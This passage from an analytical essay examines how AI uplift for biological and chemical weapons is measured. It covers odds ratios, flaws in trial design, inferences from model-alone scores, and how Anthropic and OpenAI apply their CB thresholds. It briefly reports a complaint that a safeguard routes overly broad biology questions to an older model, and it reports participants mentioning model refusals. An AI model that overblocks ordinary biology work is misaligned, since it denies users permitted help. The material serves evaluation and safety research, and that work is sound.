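Suppose, as an invented baseline, that 10% of people write a feasible protocol with only the internet. Their odds of success are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying these by AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 gives odds of 0.522, which convert to a success rate of about 34% (0.522 / 1.522). That is 3.4 times the baseline rate, not 4.7 times. AISI's confidence interval would put the success rate with the model between 24% and 47%.

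With other baselines, the same odds ratio implies very different effects:

| Success rate with internet only | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of success rates | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 | 37 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models make non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. This wording would be roughly right if the baseline success rate were 1%, but badly wrong if it were 30%, because it would imply a success rate well over 100%.

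In Hong and colleagues' cell culture result, the success rate with models was 1.25 times the rate without them, but the odds of success were 1.8 times as high. A newspaper could report either figure as the effect of AI, and the odds figure sounds much more alarming.

Transformer also quoted AISI's statement that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This describes only what people achieved with a model, so it doesn't establish uplift. In Hong and colleagues' study, some novices also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and more than half of those who completed the core sequence had only the internet.

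### What undermines an uplift trial

Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants and a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. About half of the studies dealt in some way with the worst that an attacker could do. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so problems specific to developers' own trials may not have come up.

A model can change while a trial is running, because its developer may update it or alter its filters without telling the researchers. Of the problems that practitioners described, Paskov and colleagues consider only this one truly new to research on language models. One practitioner noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests. If participants get different versions at the same time, the model group no longer receives one consistent treatment. If everyone gets the new version together, the comparison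 with the control group still works, but the result is an average across the old and new versions.

Hong and colleagues knew when new models were released and gave them to everyone in the group with model access. Their result therefore reflects the models that three developers offered that summer and cannot be attributed to any single one. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers access to fixed versions. This would make results easier to interpret, though a fixed version may be obsolete by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues, for example, finished collecting data in August 2025 and released their paper in February 2026.

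A trial can underestimate uplift if people in the control group secretly use a model. Drug trials can have the same problem, but an experimental drug is usually hard to get elsewhere, while someone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in seconds. Suppose that in an invented trial, 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model just as effectively. The control group's success rate rises to 15%, so the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15 and the model looks safer than it is.

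Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block AI services on the network, and promise not to punish people who later admit to cheating. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on both the study laptops and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. Bonuses for success can make a trial more realistic, since real attackers badly want to succeed, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

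Participants' skill with AI may be the hardest problem. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed with the same tool after six months of learning. Researchers can train everyone, as Hong and colleagues did, or divide participants by experience before randomly assigning them, so that both groups have the same mix. Specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* reported that people often use AI less than researchers expect, though some rely on it too much. Four hours of training may lead participants to use AI more, but may also encourage them to rely on it too much.

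A trial measures how well people use a model now, but a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know how well people will use it over the next few years, after they have practised and shared what works. Training participants more intensively, or recruiting people who already use AI every day, would make a trial more representative of that later use, but it cannot reproduce tools and methods that nobody has invented yet.

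The right comparison also changes as AI becomes part of ordinary software. A trial whose control group has no AI measures the total effect of having it, while one whose control group can use older models measures only what the newest model adds, which may be more useful to a developer deciding on a single release. But if each new model raised novices' success rate by 5 points over the previous one, four releases would raise it by 20 points, and each comparison with the previous model would show only 5. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. A developer can avoid it by including a group without any AI in every trial, even after most people have stopped working that way.

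## When one quantity is used as evidence for another

A controlled trial takes months, while an automated test may take an afternoon. Developers therefore often have a score for the model alone and want to know what it implies about people who use the model. This is hard to infer because few studies have measured several of these quantities on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues came closest in February 2026, when they published a comparison of novices with and without models, experts without models, and models alone.

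### Novices, experts and models on the same tests

The study had 57 participants, who all reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six sets of biology tests over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task from the two remaining sets, with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a question to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and participants could compare answers from several of them.

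Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. Overall, their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe these novices as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

| Test | Novices with models | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without models 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
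| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without models 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | Average model alone 10.7%, best model alone 21.1% |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, including the virology and human pathogen tests. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The novices' scores on the pathogen test rose as they kept working, so part of their lead may come from the extra time. Novices with and without models had the same time limits, so the experts' shorter time doesn't affect the estimate of uplift.

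The scores in the table also come from only ten people. Some of the study's participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using models. The experts worked without models, so the study can't show whether novices with models would match experts who also have them.

Models alone scored 24 percentage points higher than the novices who used them on the molecular biology test, and 18 points higher on LAB-Bench. This is surprising because the researchers gave the models a single prompt per question, while the novices could question them at length.

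Humanity's Last Exam appears to be an exception, but the evidence is weak. The study used 18 of its questions, and five correct answers would give 27.8%. The lead over the best model equals about one question, and a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online.

### Why people lose some of what a model can do

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that such losses are normal. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

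The second figure depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the people did better, the pair outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but still 0.74 better than the people alone.

Both effects occurred in the experiment on fake hotel reviews described earlier, where people did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI did alone.

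Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision. A novice with a virology question has to make that decision about an answer they can't judge. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation.

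These experiments date from before mid-2023, and about 85% of the results come from tasks with fixed options. On those tasks, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. On open-ended tasks, such as writing, they did better by 0.19, though this difference could be due to chance. Planning an attack is more like the open-ended tasks, so the average loss may not apply to it.

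*AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues' later update on generative AI, again found that people gained most where the AI was stronger alone. Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the work. The 2024 analysis could hardly examine this because only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so future trials would need to test whether the division caused the improvement.

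### "The model beats experts, so novices will gain"

The inference that a model that beats experts will help novices has reasonable support, because such a model will nearly always be stronger than a novice, and people gain most from an AI that is stronger than they are. The inference also requires that novices lack what the model supplies, that they get it from the model and use it, and that the model's answer makes up most of the task.

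All of this was true of the virology test. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, and the novices in their own study scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them.

Everyone who worked on Long-Form Virology, one of the coding sets, received the published paper that describes the method behind the task, so novices already had what they needed. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues think that having the paper meant participants had to read for information rather than search for it.

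Gupta and colleagues found that a model can give novices instructions without making a material difference. In every domain, at least 96% of the teams with the model received technical instructions from it, but only the radiological plans met the study's test for uplift. The researchers identified instructions by matching keywords, so this figure doesn't show that the instructions were useful or that anyone followed them.

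Getting the answer is also only a small part of some tasks. Hong and colleagues had participants do the laboratory work themselves and found no clear gain from models of the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version of this inference:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is human uplift, each BM is the model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is the weight given to that benchmark. Researchers would estimate the weights from past trials. A developer could then predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run a trial only as a spot check or when the prediction exceeded a set limit.

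This is better than assuming that high scores mean high uplift, because later trials can show that the weights are wrong. But a trial of one model on one task provides only one value of U, and estimating even five weights reliably would take far more than five trials. Weights estimated from written tests would also give misleading predictions for laboratory work, since similar models produced very different gains in the two settings.

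### "Novices gained nothing, so the model is weak"

A trial can find no gain even when the model is strong. The participants may have used the model badly, the task may have been too easy or too hard for anyone's result to change, or the trial may have been too small to detect a gain. On one of the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues took from ABC-Bench, a set of biological coding tasks, neither group scored at all. That result provides little information about how much models would help on a slightly easier task.

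Novices' scores with a model can greatly understate the model's ability. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, and experts scored 32.5%. Novices using the models scored 25.3%, so judging the models by the novices' results would make them look worse than the experts.

Participants' motivation may matter too. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants. If this is because they make less effort, a trial with unmotivated participants would underestimate how much a determined attacker could gain.

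Researchers who want to claim that a model makes little difference need more than a non-significant result. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers first decide how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out effects of that size. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues rules out a fivefold gain on the core tasks, but not a doubling.

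Vaccaro and colleagues also want safety trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and to report results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons. They reason that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. The strict test that Gupta and colleagues used makes false alarms less likely but makes missing a real effect more likely.

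Testers have little need for this inference anyway, since they can measure the model alone for a fraction of the cost of a trial.

### "An expert succeeded with it, so it can act alone"

This inference assumes that the expert did nothing essential. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, tested a case where that was false. They gave 45 skilled coders programming tasks to do with and without AI, and tested five models on tasks of this kind. The models alone passed 0.67% of the time, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%.

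Working separately, the people and the models could have passed at most 19.56% of the tasks between them. At least 11 percentage points of the 31% joint score therefore came from tasks that neither would have passed alone. Anyone who saw only the joint score and concluded that the models could do these tasks by themselves would have been almost completely wrong.

Luo and colleagues designed their tasks to produce a large gap. They built in obstacles such as vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. They kept a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of its examples and no leading model solved more than 10%. They also included tedious parts that are slow to do by hand. The result shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

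If the expert only passed on the model's work, or if software could replace what the expert did, it is safe to infer from their success that the model could do the task alone. Even if it couldn't, a later model might, because a developer can train it on the kind of guidance that experts had to give the last one. Success with an expert is therefore a reason to keep testing what models can do alone.

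### "It failed alone, so people with it will fail"

The *CentaurEval* result also contradicts this inference, at least for skilled users. Whether the inference holds for other people depends on what the model was missing and whether they could supply it.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and people do the steps they can and leave the rest to a model. One technician knows how to do only step four.

| | Expert, can do all ten steps | Technician, can do only step four | Novice, can do none |
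|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Older model, can do every step except four | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Newer model, can do all ten steps | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The older model fails alone, and the novice fails with its help, but the technician succeeds with it. A low score for the model alone is therefore better evidence about novices than about people with relevant training, provided that the model failed for lack of ability. If it failed because it refused, lacked a tool or ran out of tokens, even a novice might be able to fix the problem.

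This limits what developers can conclude from tests meant to rule out an ability. If a model gets stuck at one step, the report should specify which step, so that readers can judge how many people could complete it.

### "Experts gain little, so novices will too"

The expert in the table gains nothing from either model because they could already do the task, while the novice can do it only with the newer model. In RAND's cyber trial, novices also gained more than technical participants on the easiest chain, although the difference could have been due to chance.

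Experts' gains are informative about novices only if the experts had room to improve. On the virology test, experts without models scored 22.2%, so they had room to improve. If they had practiced using a model and still scored about 22% with it, the model probably wouldn't have been much help on those questions. Even then, a novice might have gained from basic explanations that the experts didn't need.

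### Whether expert uplift comes first

Some people who work on biosecurity argue that a model will help experts before it helps novices. Experts know what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and need help with fewer steps. On this view, a developer that waits for trial evidence of novice uplift will learn of the danger only after experts have benefited for some time.

Two past cases give the argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People like these may be held back by one or two gaps in their knowledge, which a model could fill.

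The ten-step example supports a narrower version of the claim. The technician gains from the older model, the novice gains only from the newer one, and the full expert gains from neither. People with partial skills benefit first, and a trial that included only complete beginners and leading specialists would miss them.

On self-contained questions, however, novices can gain before experts do. Suppose a model alone scored 15% on the virology test. Novices who copied its answers would go from about 5% to 15%, while experts who did the same would fall from 22% to 15%. A steadily improving model overtakes novices before it overtakes experts, so this order holds wherever copying the answer is enough. Experts might still get ideas from a weaker model, but they would have to recognise which of its answers were good.

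Another reason to care about novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose 1,000 novices and two experts each attempt one attack. Raising the novices' success rate by 0.1 percentage points adds one expected success, while raising the experts' by 30 points adds 0.6. But the experts' attacks could be much worse, so the additional successes wouldn't necessarily make novices the more dangerous group.

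The early-warning argument applies whichever group is more dangerous, since even a developer that worries only about novices would want to know that people with partial training had started to benefit from a model. The claim that they benefit before novices do is plausible for long tasks that need several skills, but doubtful for single questions. Testing it would require measuring both groups with successive models, which none of the trials described so far has done.

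Experts are harder to study because they are few and differ widely in what they know. A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each expert does one task with the model and a comparable one without it, and half of them start with the model. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for the ten people who alternated between conditions.

### If a novice need only state a goal

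Another objection is that capable agents will make the distinction obsolete. If a novice can type a goal and leave an agent to do the rest, what novices achieve with the model (NAI) will approach what the model achieves alone (A). In RAND's later test of its cyber challenges, Claude Code solved them all from prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, which makes this plausible.

Two things have to be true for the scores to meet. Novices have to hand over the whole task, and the model has to do as well with their instructions as with a tester's. A simple formula separates the two:

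NAI = h × Aₙ + (1 − h) × M

Here h is the share of novices who hand over the whole task to the model, Aₙ is the model's success rate with instructions that novices write, and M is the success rate of novices who stay involved. Suppose A is 80%, Aₙ is 60%, h is 70% and M is 20%. NAI is then 48%. It would rise to 80% if every novice handed over the whole task and their instructions worked as well as the tester's.

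Both conditions are becoming easier to meet. Agents can ask about missing details or work them out, and people may learn that interfering lowers their score. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study mostly used models to get answers, so the gaps the study found may be larger than they would be with current agents.

Even with complete convergence, a tester would still need four of the five scores. Novice uplift would become A − N, so the tester would still have to measure what novices achieve without the model. Experts could also achieve more with the model than it achieves alone, as the programmers in *CentaurEval* did.

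Physical work can keep NAI far below A. If a model writes a workable laboratory plan 90% of the time, and novices can carry out a workable plan 5% of the time, their overall success rate is 4.5%. A model that planned perfectly would raise it only to 5%. To help novices much more, the model would have to improve their practical work or let them avoid it. Automated laboratories might eventually let them avoid it. Novices with models did significantly better than those without on an ABC-Bench task involving laboratory robots, but the equipment was simulated, and a real laboratory could refuse the job.

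Access matters because testers often measure A with a helpful-only version of the model and a generous budget, while the public gets a version with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hinder misuse from the finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure comes from what people happened to mention in written comments, and about a quarter of them did mention a refusal. They were also asking for help with test questions rather than with an attack, and the models date from mid-2025. If a filter now sends a novice's biology request to an older model, the relevant value of A is the older model's.

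Novices must also be able to judge results, unless the agent's first attempt is reliable or software can check it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who reported 100% confidence were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them, so their judgement was better with models but still poor. Poor judgement matters less for a computer break-in, where success is usually obvious, than for a laboratory plan. NAI is therefore likely to approach A much sooner for software tasks with a clear result than for laboratory biology.

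## Biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. The thresholds mostly concern what people could do with a model, but much of the published evidence comes from models working alone. Inferring that a model will help novices because it outperforms experts can therefore affect which safeguards a company applies.

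### What each threshold concerns

CB-1 is a threshold for human uplift. Anthropic defines it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. These people could be biology graduates or novices in biology, since a physics degree would also qualify.

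OpenAI's High threshold is similarly based on human uplift. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful "counterfactual" help in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" help is help beyond what people could get without the model.

OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used those available in 2023 for its 2025 cards. Fixing the year stops the baseline from rising with each new model, but the baseline is hard to reproduce in a trial because a control group recruited today searches today's internet. If the internet has become more useful to novices since the baseline year, trials will understate uplift as the companies define it.

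A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold through human-assisted capability, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It can also reach the threshold through autonomous capability, if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Anyone announcing that a model had reached Critical in biology would need to specify which of these it could do, since they call for different safeguards.

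Anthropic has changed the wording of its higher threshold at least twice. The version used for Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026 appears in *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on that model's system card.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model must do | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4, in cards up to February 2026 | State weapons programmes with moderate resources | Substantially uplift them | Expert uplift |
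| CB-2, for Mythos Preview | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly help them to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Expert uplift |
| CB-2, for Mythos 5.1 | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | Human-assisted capability |

Suppose a model lets a team that already has its specialist work twice as fast. That could count as significant help under the Mythos Preview wording, but it would not meet the Mythos 5.1 wording because the model has not replaced anyone. However, the newer wording requires only the potential for catastrophic harm, while the older one required damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

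The difference matters for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic judged that it did not cross CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the Mythos Preview wording, that sentence nearly amounts to a finding that the model crossed the threshold, with only the scale of the damage left open. Under the Mythos 5.1 wording, the two statements are compatible, because a model can speed up a team's work considerably without replacing the member who is hardest to find.

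### From test scores to CB-1

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test combine text with images. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while the average for expert virologists is 22.1%. These scores compare the model alone (A) with experts who have no model (E), whereas CB-1 concerns the difference a model makes to people with basic training.

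Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored much higher on this test when they used models, and a novice who copied all of Mythos 5.1's answers would score 58%. But making a weapon also takes a workable plan and practical laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in laboratory work from mid-2025 models.

OpenAI makes the same kind of comparison in its troubleshooting test, where a model has to find errors in laboratory procedures. The baseline is 36.4%, the score of the expert at the 80th percentile. A model that exceeds it has done better than most of the experts, but the score does not measure how much the model would help a beginner in the laboratory.

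Scoring above the expert average on the virology test also does little to separate models that Anthropic considers dangerous from those it does not. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that every model it compared had exceeded that average, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. It released both under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which has weaker safeguards than the ASL-3 standard it required for models that could help people with basic training make weapons. Sixteen months later, Anthropic used a score above the same average to support its assessment that Mythos 5.1 may cross CB-1.

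Small score differences on the test deserve little weight either. An update to the test software lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 59% to 55% and raised Mythos 5's from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

Anthropic has also changed what counts as a worrying result on the DNA-screening test that it plans to retire. In 2025, a model reached the mark if it fully succeeded on at least one pathogen against several screening methods. By September 2026, even the "low concern" mark required success on all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one of the ten, which is far below the new mark but could have met the 2025 one, depending on how many screening methods the design evaded. "Below the mark" is therefore not comparable between the 2025 and 2026 cards.

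One test in the May 2025 card explicitly treats the model's answers as a stand-in for those of a novice using the model. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the model's answers with those of people at several levels of training. The threshold was for the model, "proxying for an 'uplifted novice'", to match or beat experts on at least 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17.

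Here the model's own score (A) stands in for the score of novices using it (NAI). This is reasonable when the model falls short, because a novice usually can't correct a model's mistakes about a field they don't know. If the model had reached 27, the substitution would have been much harder to justify, since people often get less from a model than it achieves alone. Anthropic also considered this test unreliable because people graded the answers.

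### Treating the threshold as crossed

Anthropic applies the same safeguards to Mythos 5.1 as to earlier models that it already treated, out of caution, as having CB-1 capabilities. Its main argument is that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than those models, and it does not claim that its test scores establish novice uplift. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it first treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. It activated the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

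This approach makes sense if missing a dangerous ability would be much worse than restricting a harmless model. It also lets a developer act before anyone has run a trial that takes months. But readers may mistake the precaution for a finding. The executive summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card states that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", while the detailed sections conclude only that it may have them.

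The summary also shortens the definition to helping someone synthesize a known weapon, although CB-1 also requires help with using it. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, says the Fable models have safeguards because their underlying abilities are advanced enough for people to misuse them to create dangerous weapons. None of these statements is clearly false, but someone who reads only the summary or the product page would not learn how much uncertainty remains.

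For CB-1, the mismatch between evidence and threshold biases the decision toward false alarms. A written test leaves out practical work, and a model's own score tends to exceed what novices achieve with its help. The precaution adds to this bias. False alarms burden legitimate users. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that Fable 5 hands a sometimes "comically" broad range of biology questions to an older model.

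### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, a decision that drew on a direct measurement of human uplift. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, but its description of the trial does not give the participants' scientific training. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

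| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. The control group scored 25%, so uplift of 2.8 times would mean a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, which is 7 percentage points lower.

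No model could have reached the upper cut-off in this trial, so relying on it would have made even a dangerous model seem safe. A perfect score would have been only 4 times the control group's. If "raw uplift" means the difference between scores as a fraction of the scale, its maximum was 0.75, which is also below the cut-off. Anthropic had derived its cut-offs from an analysis of overall risk and applied similar ones to a written test, where the control group's score limited the possible effect.

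Anthropic instead relied on the lower cut-off of 2.8. Opus 4 scored just below it, which Anthropic concluded was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. The trial's small size supports this caution. If each group had nine people and the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, so the true effect could easily have been above the cut-off.

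The trial was only part of the case for ASL-3. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte noted substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. In the best of five attempts, Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on one of the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic then called its "rule-in" mark for ASL-3. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a provisional measure, without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, partly because that model provided less uplift.

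The trial measured the right quantity for the threshold, unlike most of the evidence for CB-1 in the Mythos 5.1 card. However, participants only had to write a plan, and Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are substantially weaker proxies for real situations, where people also need materials, persistence and practical skill. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4, make it more likely that the plan-writing trial overstated the practical danger, so the mismatch between the written task and real situations again makes a false alarm more likely.

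### Ruling out the higher threshold with models alone

At the higher thresholds, developers use tests of models working alone mainly to rule out dangerous abilities. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on six short computational biology tasks. Each task had a lower cut-off score, and failing to pass it counted as evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability. Opus 4.5 passed the cut-off on three tasks, which Anthropic counted as support for its judgement that the model did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold.

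CBRN-4 concerns uplift to state programmes, which employ experts. A model that gets stuck at one step can still enable someone who can do that step to succeed, as the technician example in the previous section showed. Opus 4.5's failures on three tasks are good evidence that it could not do all of this work by itself, but weaker evidence that it could not substantially help a team of scientists.

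Anthropic made a similar inference from a test of basic bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. On the questions that human experts had also attempted, Opus 4.5 scored 73% and the experts 62%. Because the model was only modestly better, Anthropic did not believe that it significantly accelerated the work. But a model can speed up experts without being more accurate than they are. If an analysis takes an expert a week and a model does it equally well in an hour, the expert could save most of the week.

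In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the lower mark on all six computational biology tasks, and that its automated tests no longer provided much useful evidence for ruling out CBRN-4 capability. Passing the tasks did not show that the model was dangerous, so Anthropic turned mainly to uplift trials and expert red teaming.

For CB-2, Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics used harder tests with unpublished data. In one, the model uses some RNA sequences and their measured scores to predict the scores of others and design new sequences that should score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set two marks for a model's average performance, at the 75th percentile of these people's scores and at the best person's score.

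Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark on both prediction and design. On prediction, it also exceeded the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human result.

In the other test, the model predicts whether altered versions of the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. The score to beat is that of a specialised protein model used in a simple way. Mythos 5.1 beat it by reasoning alone, without the protein model or any training data. The test has no human baseline, so it does not show how Mythos 5.1 compares with a human specialist or whether a team could do without one.

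Both tests can only rule an ability out, so Mythos 5.1's high scores do not show whether the model crosses the CB-2 threshold. The judgement that it falls short must therefore rest on other evidence.

At the higher thresholds, testing a model without human users tends to give false reassurance when a developer treats the model's failure as ruling out danger, because the users these thresholds concern are the most able to work around a model's weak points. Once a model passes the tests, they no longer provide any reassurance.

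### An expert trial close to its limit

Anthropic's judgement on Opus 4.5 also drew on a trial that measured expert uplift directly. Anthropic gave people with PhD-level expertise four days to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. One group had the model, and a control group had only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would be concerned if the group with the model scored more than twice as high as the control group or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

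The group with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8%, which was 1.97 times the control group's score, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. The control group therefore scored about 34%, and the model group was about one percentage point below the limit of twice the control group's score. The ratio was 1.82 in an earlier trial, which used Claude Opus 4 and allowed only two days.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for relying mostly on this trial to rule out CBRN-4. He argued that the result was extremely close to the limit and that it was unclear how much confidence a text-based trial deserved. He agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but partly for reasons outside the card, such as METR's time horizons and an assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big step up from earlier models. He would have been much less sure based on the card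 alone. He recommended more outside review of Anthropic's biological tests.

One commenter speculated that Opus 4.5 received much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than earlier Opus models. If so, earlier models are a less reliable guide to Opus 4.5, which weakens one of Greenblatt's reasons for accepting Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic had conceded much of the criticism in the card. It wrote that the case for ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would like, mainly because it had a limited understanding of state weapons programmes and what they lack. It also defended the limits as very conservative, arguing that a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

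A simple calculation supports this defence. If each of the 18 possible failures occurs independently and with the same probability, an average of 4.5 failures puts that probability at 25%. The chance of a protocol with no failures is then 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. In practice, failures probably cluster, which would make a protocol with no failures more likely than this. A state programme could also choose its best plan and have colleagues check it. The average may therefore understate how useful the model would be to a well-organised team.

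After further analysis and discussions with experts, Anthropic lowered the failure limit for Opus 4.6, so that only an average below 1.8 failures would raise concern. On the same assumptions, an average of 1.8 gives a 15% chance that a protocol has no failures, so the new limit is closer to the point at which protocols would start to work. But a model can also improve much further before its result counts as a warning.

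The change did not affect the outcome, because the group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which was also on the safe side of the old limit. Anthropic's description of the new trial omits the other limit, twice the control group's score, which Opus 4.5 had nearly reached. It also gives the Opus 4.5 group's score as 61% rather than 66.8%. That difference is much larger than the one point that had separated Opus 4.5 from the limit, so the original result was too close to be clear evidence either way.

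Anthropic ran a further trial with 20 molecular biologists, who had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Participants with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would be concerned only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the second condition was not met.

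These trials measured expert uplift, the quantity used in CBRN-4, so they are better evidence than any score for a model alone. However, a few PhD-level scientists writing for a few days differ from a state programme that has laboratories and can test and revise its work over years. The measured uplift could therefore be too high if laboratory work is the main obstacle, or too low if the programme could use the model at every stage. For Opus 4.5, false reassurance was the greater risk, because Anthropic used a result almost at its own warning limit to support a judgement that the model was below the threshold.

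### Why Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2

The evidence on the higher threshold has since become less direct. Anthropic included two uplift trials in its card for Mythos Preview, but for Mythos 5.1 it lists uplift trials among its methods without giving scores from any controlled comparison. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out how much the CB-2 judgement depends on human-intensive evaluations.

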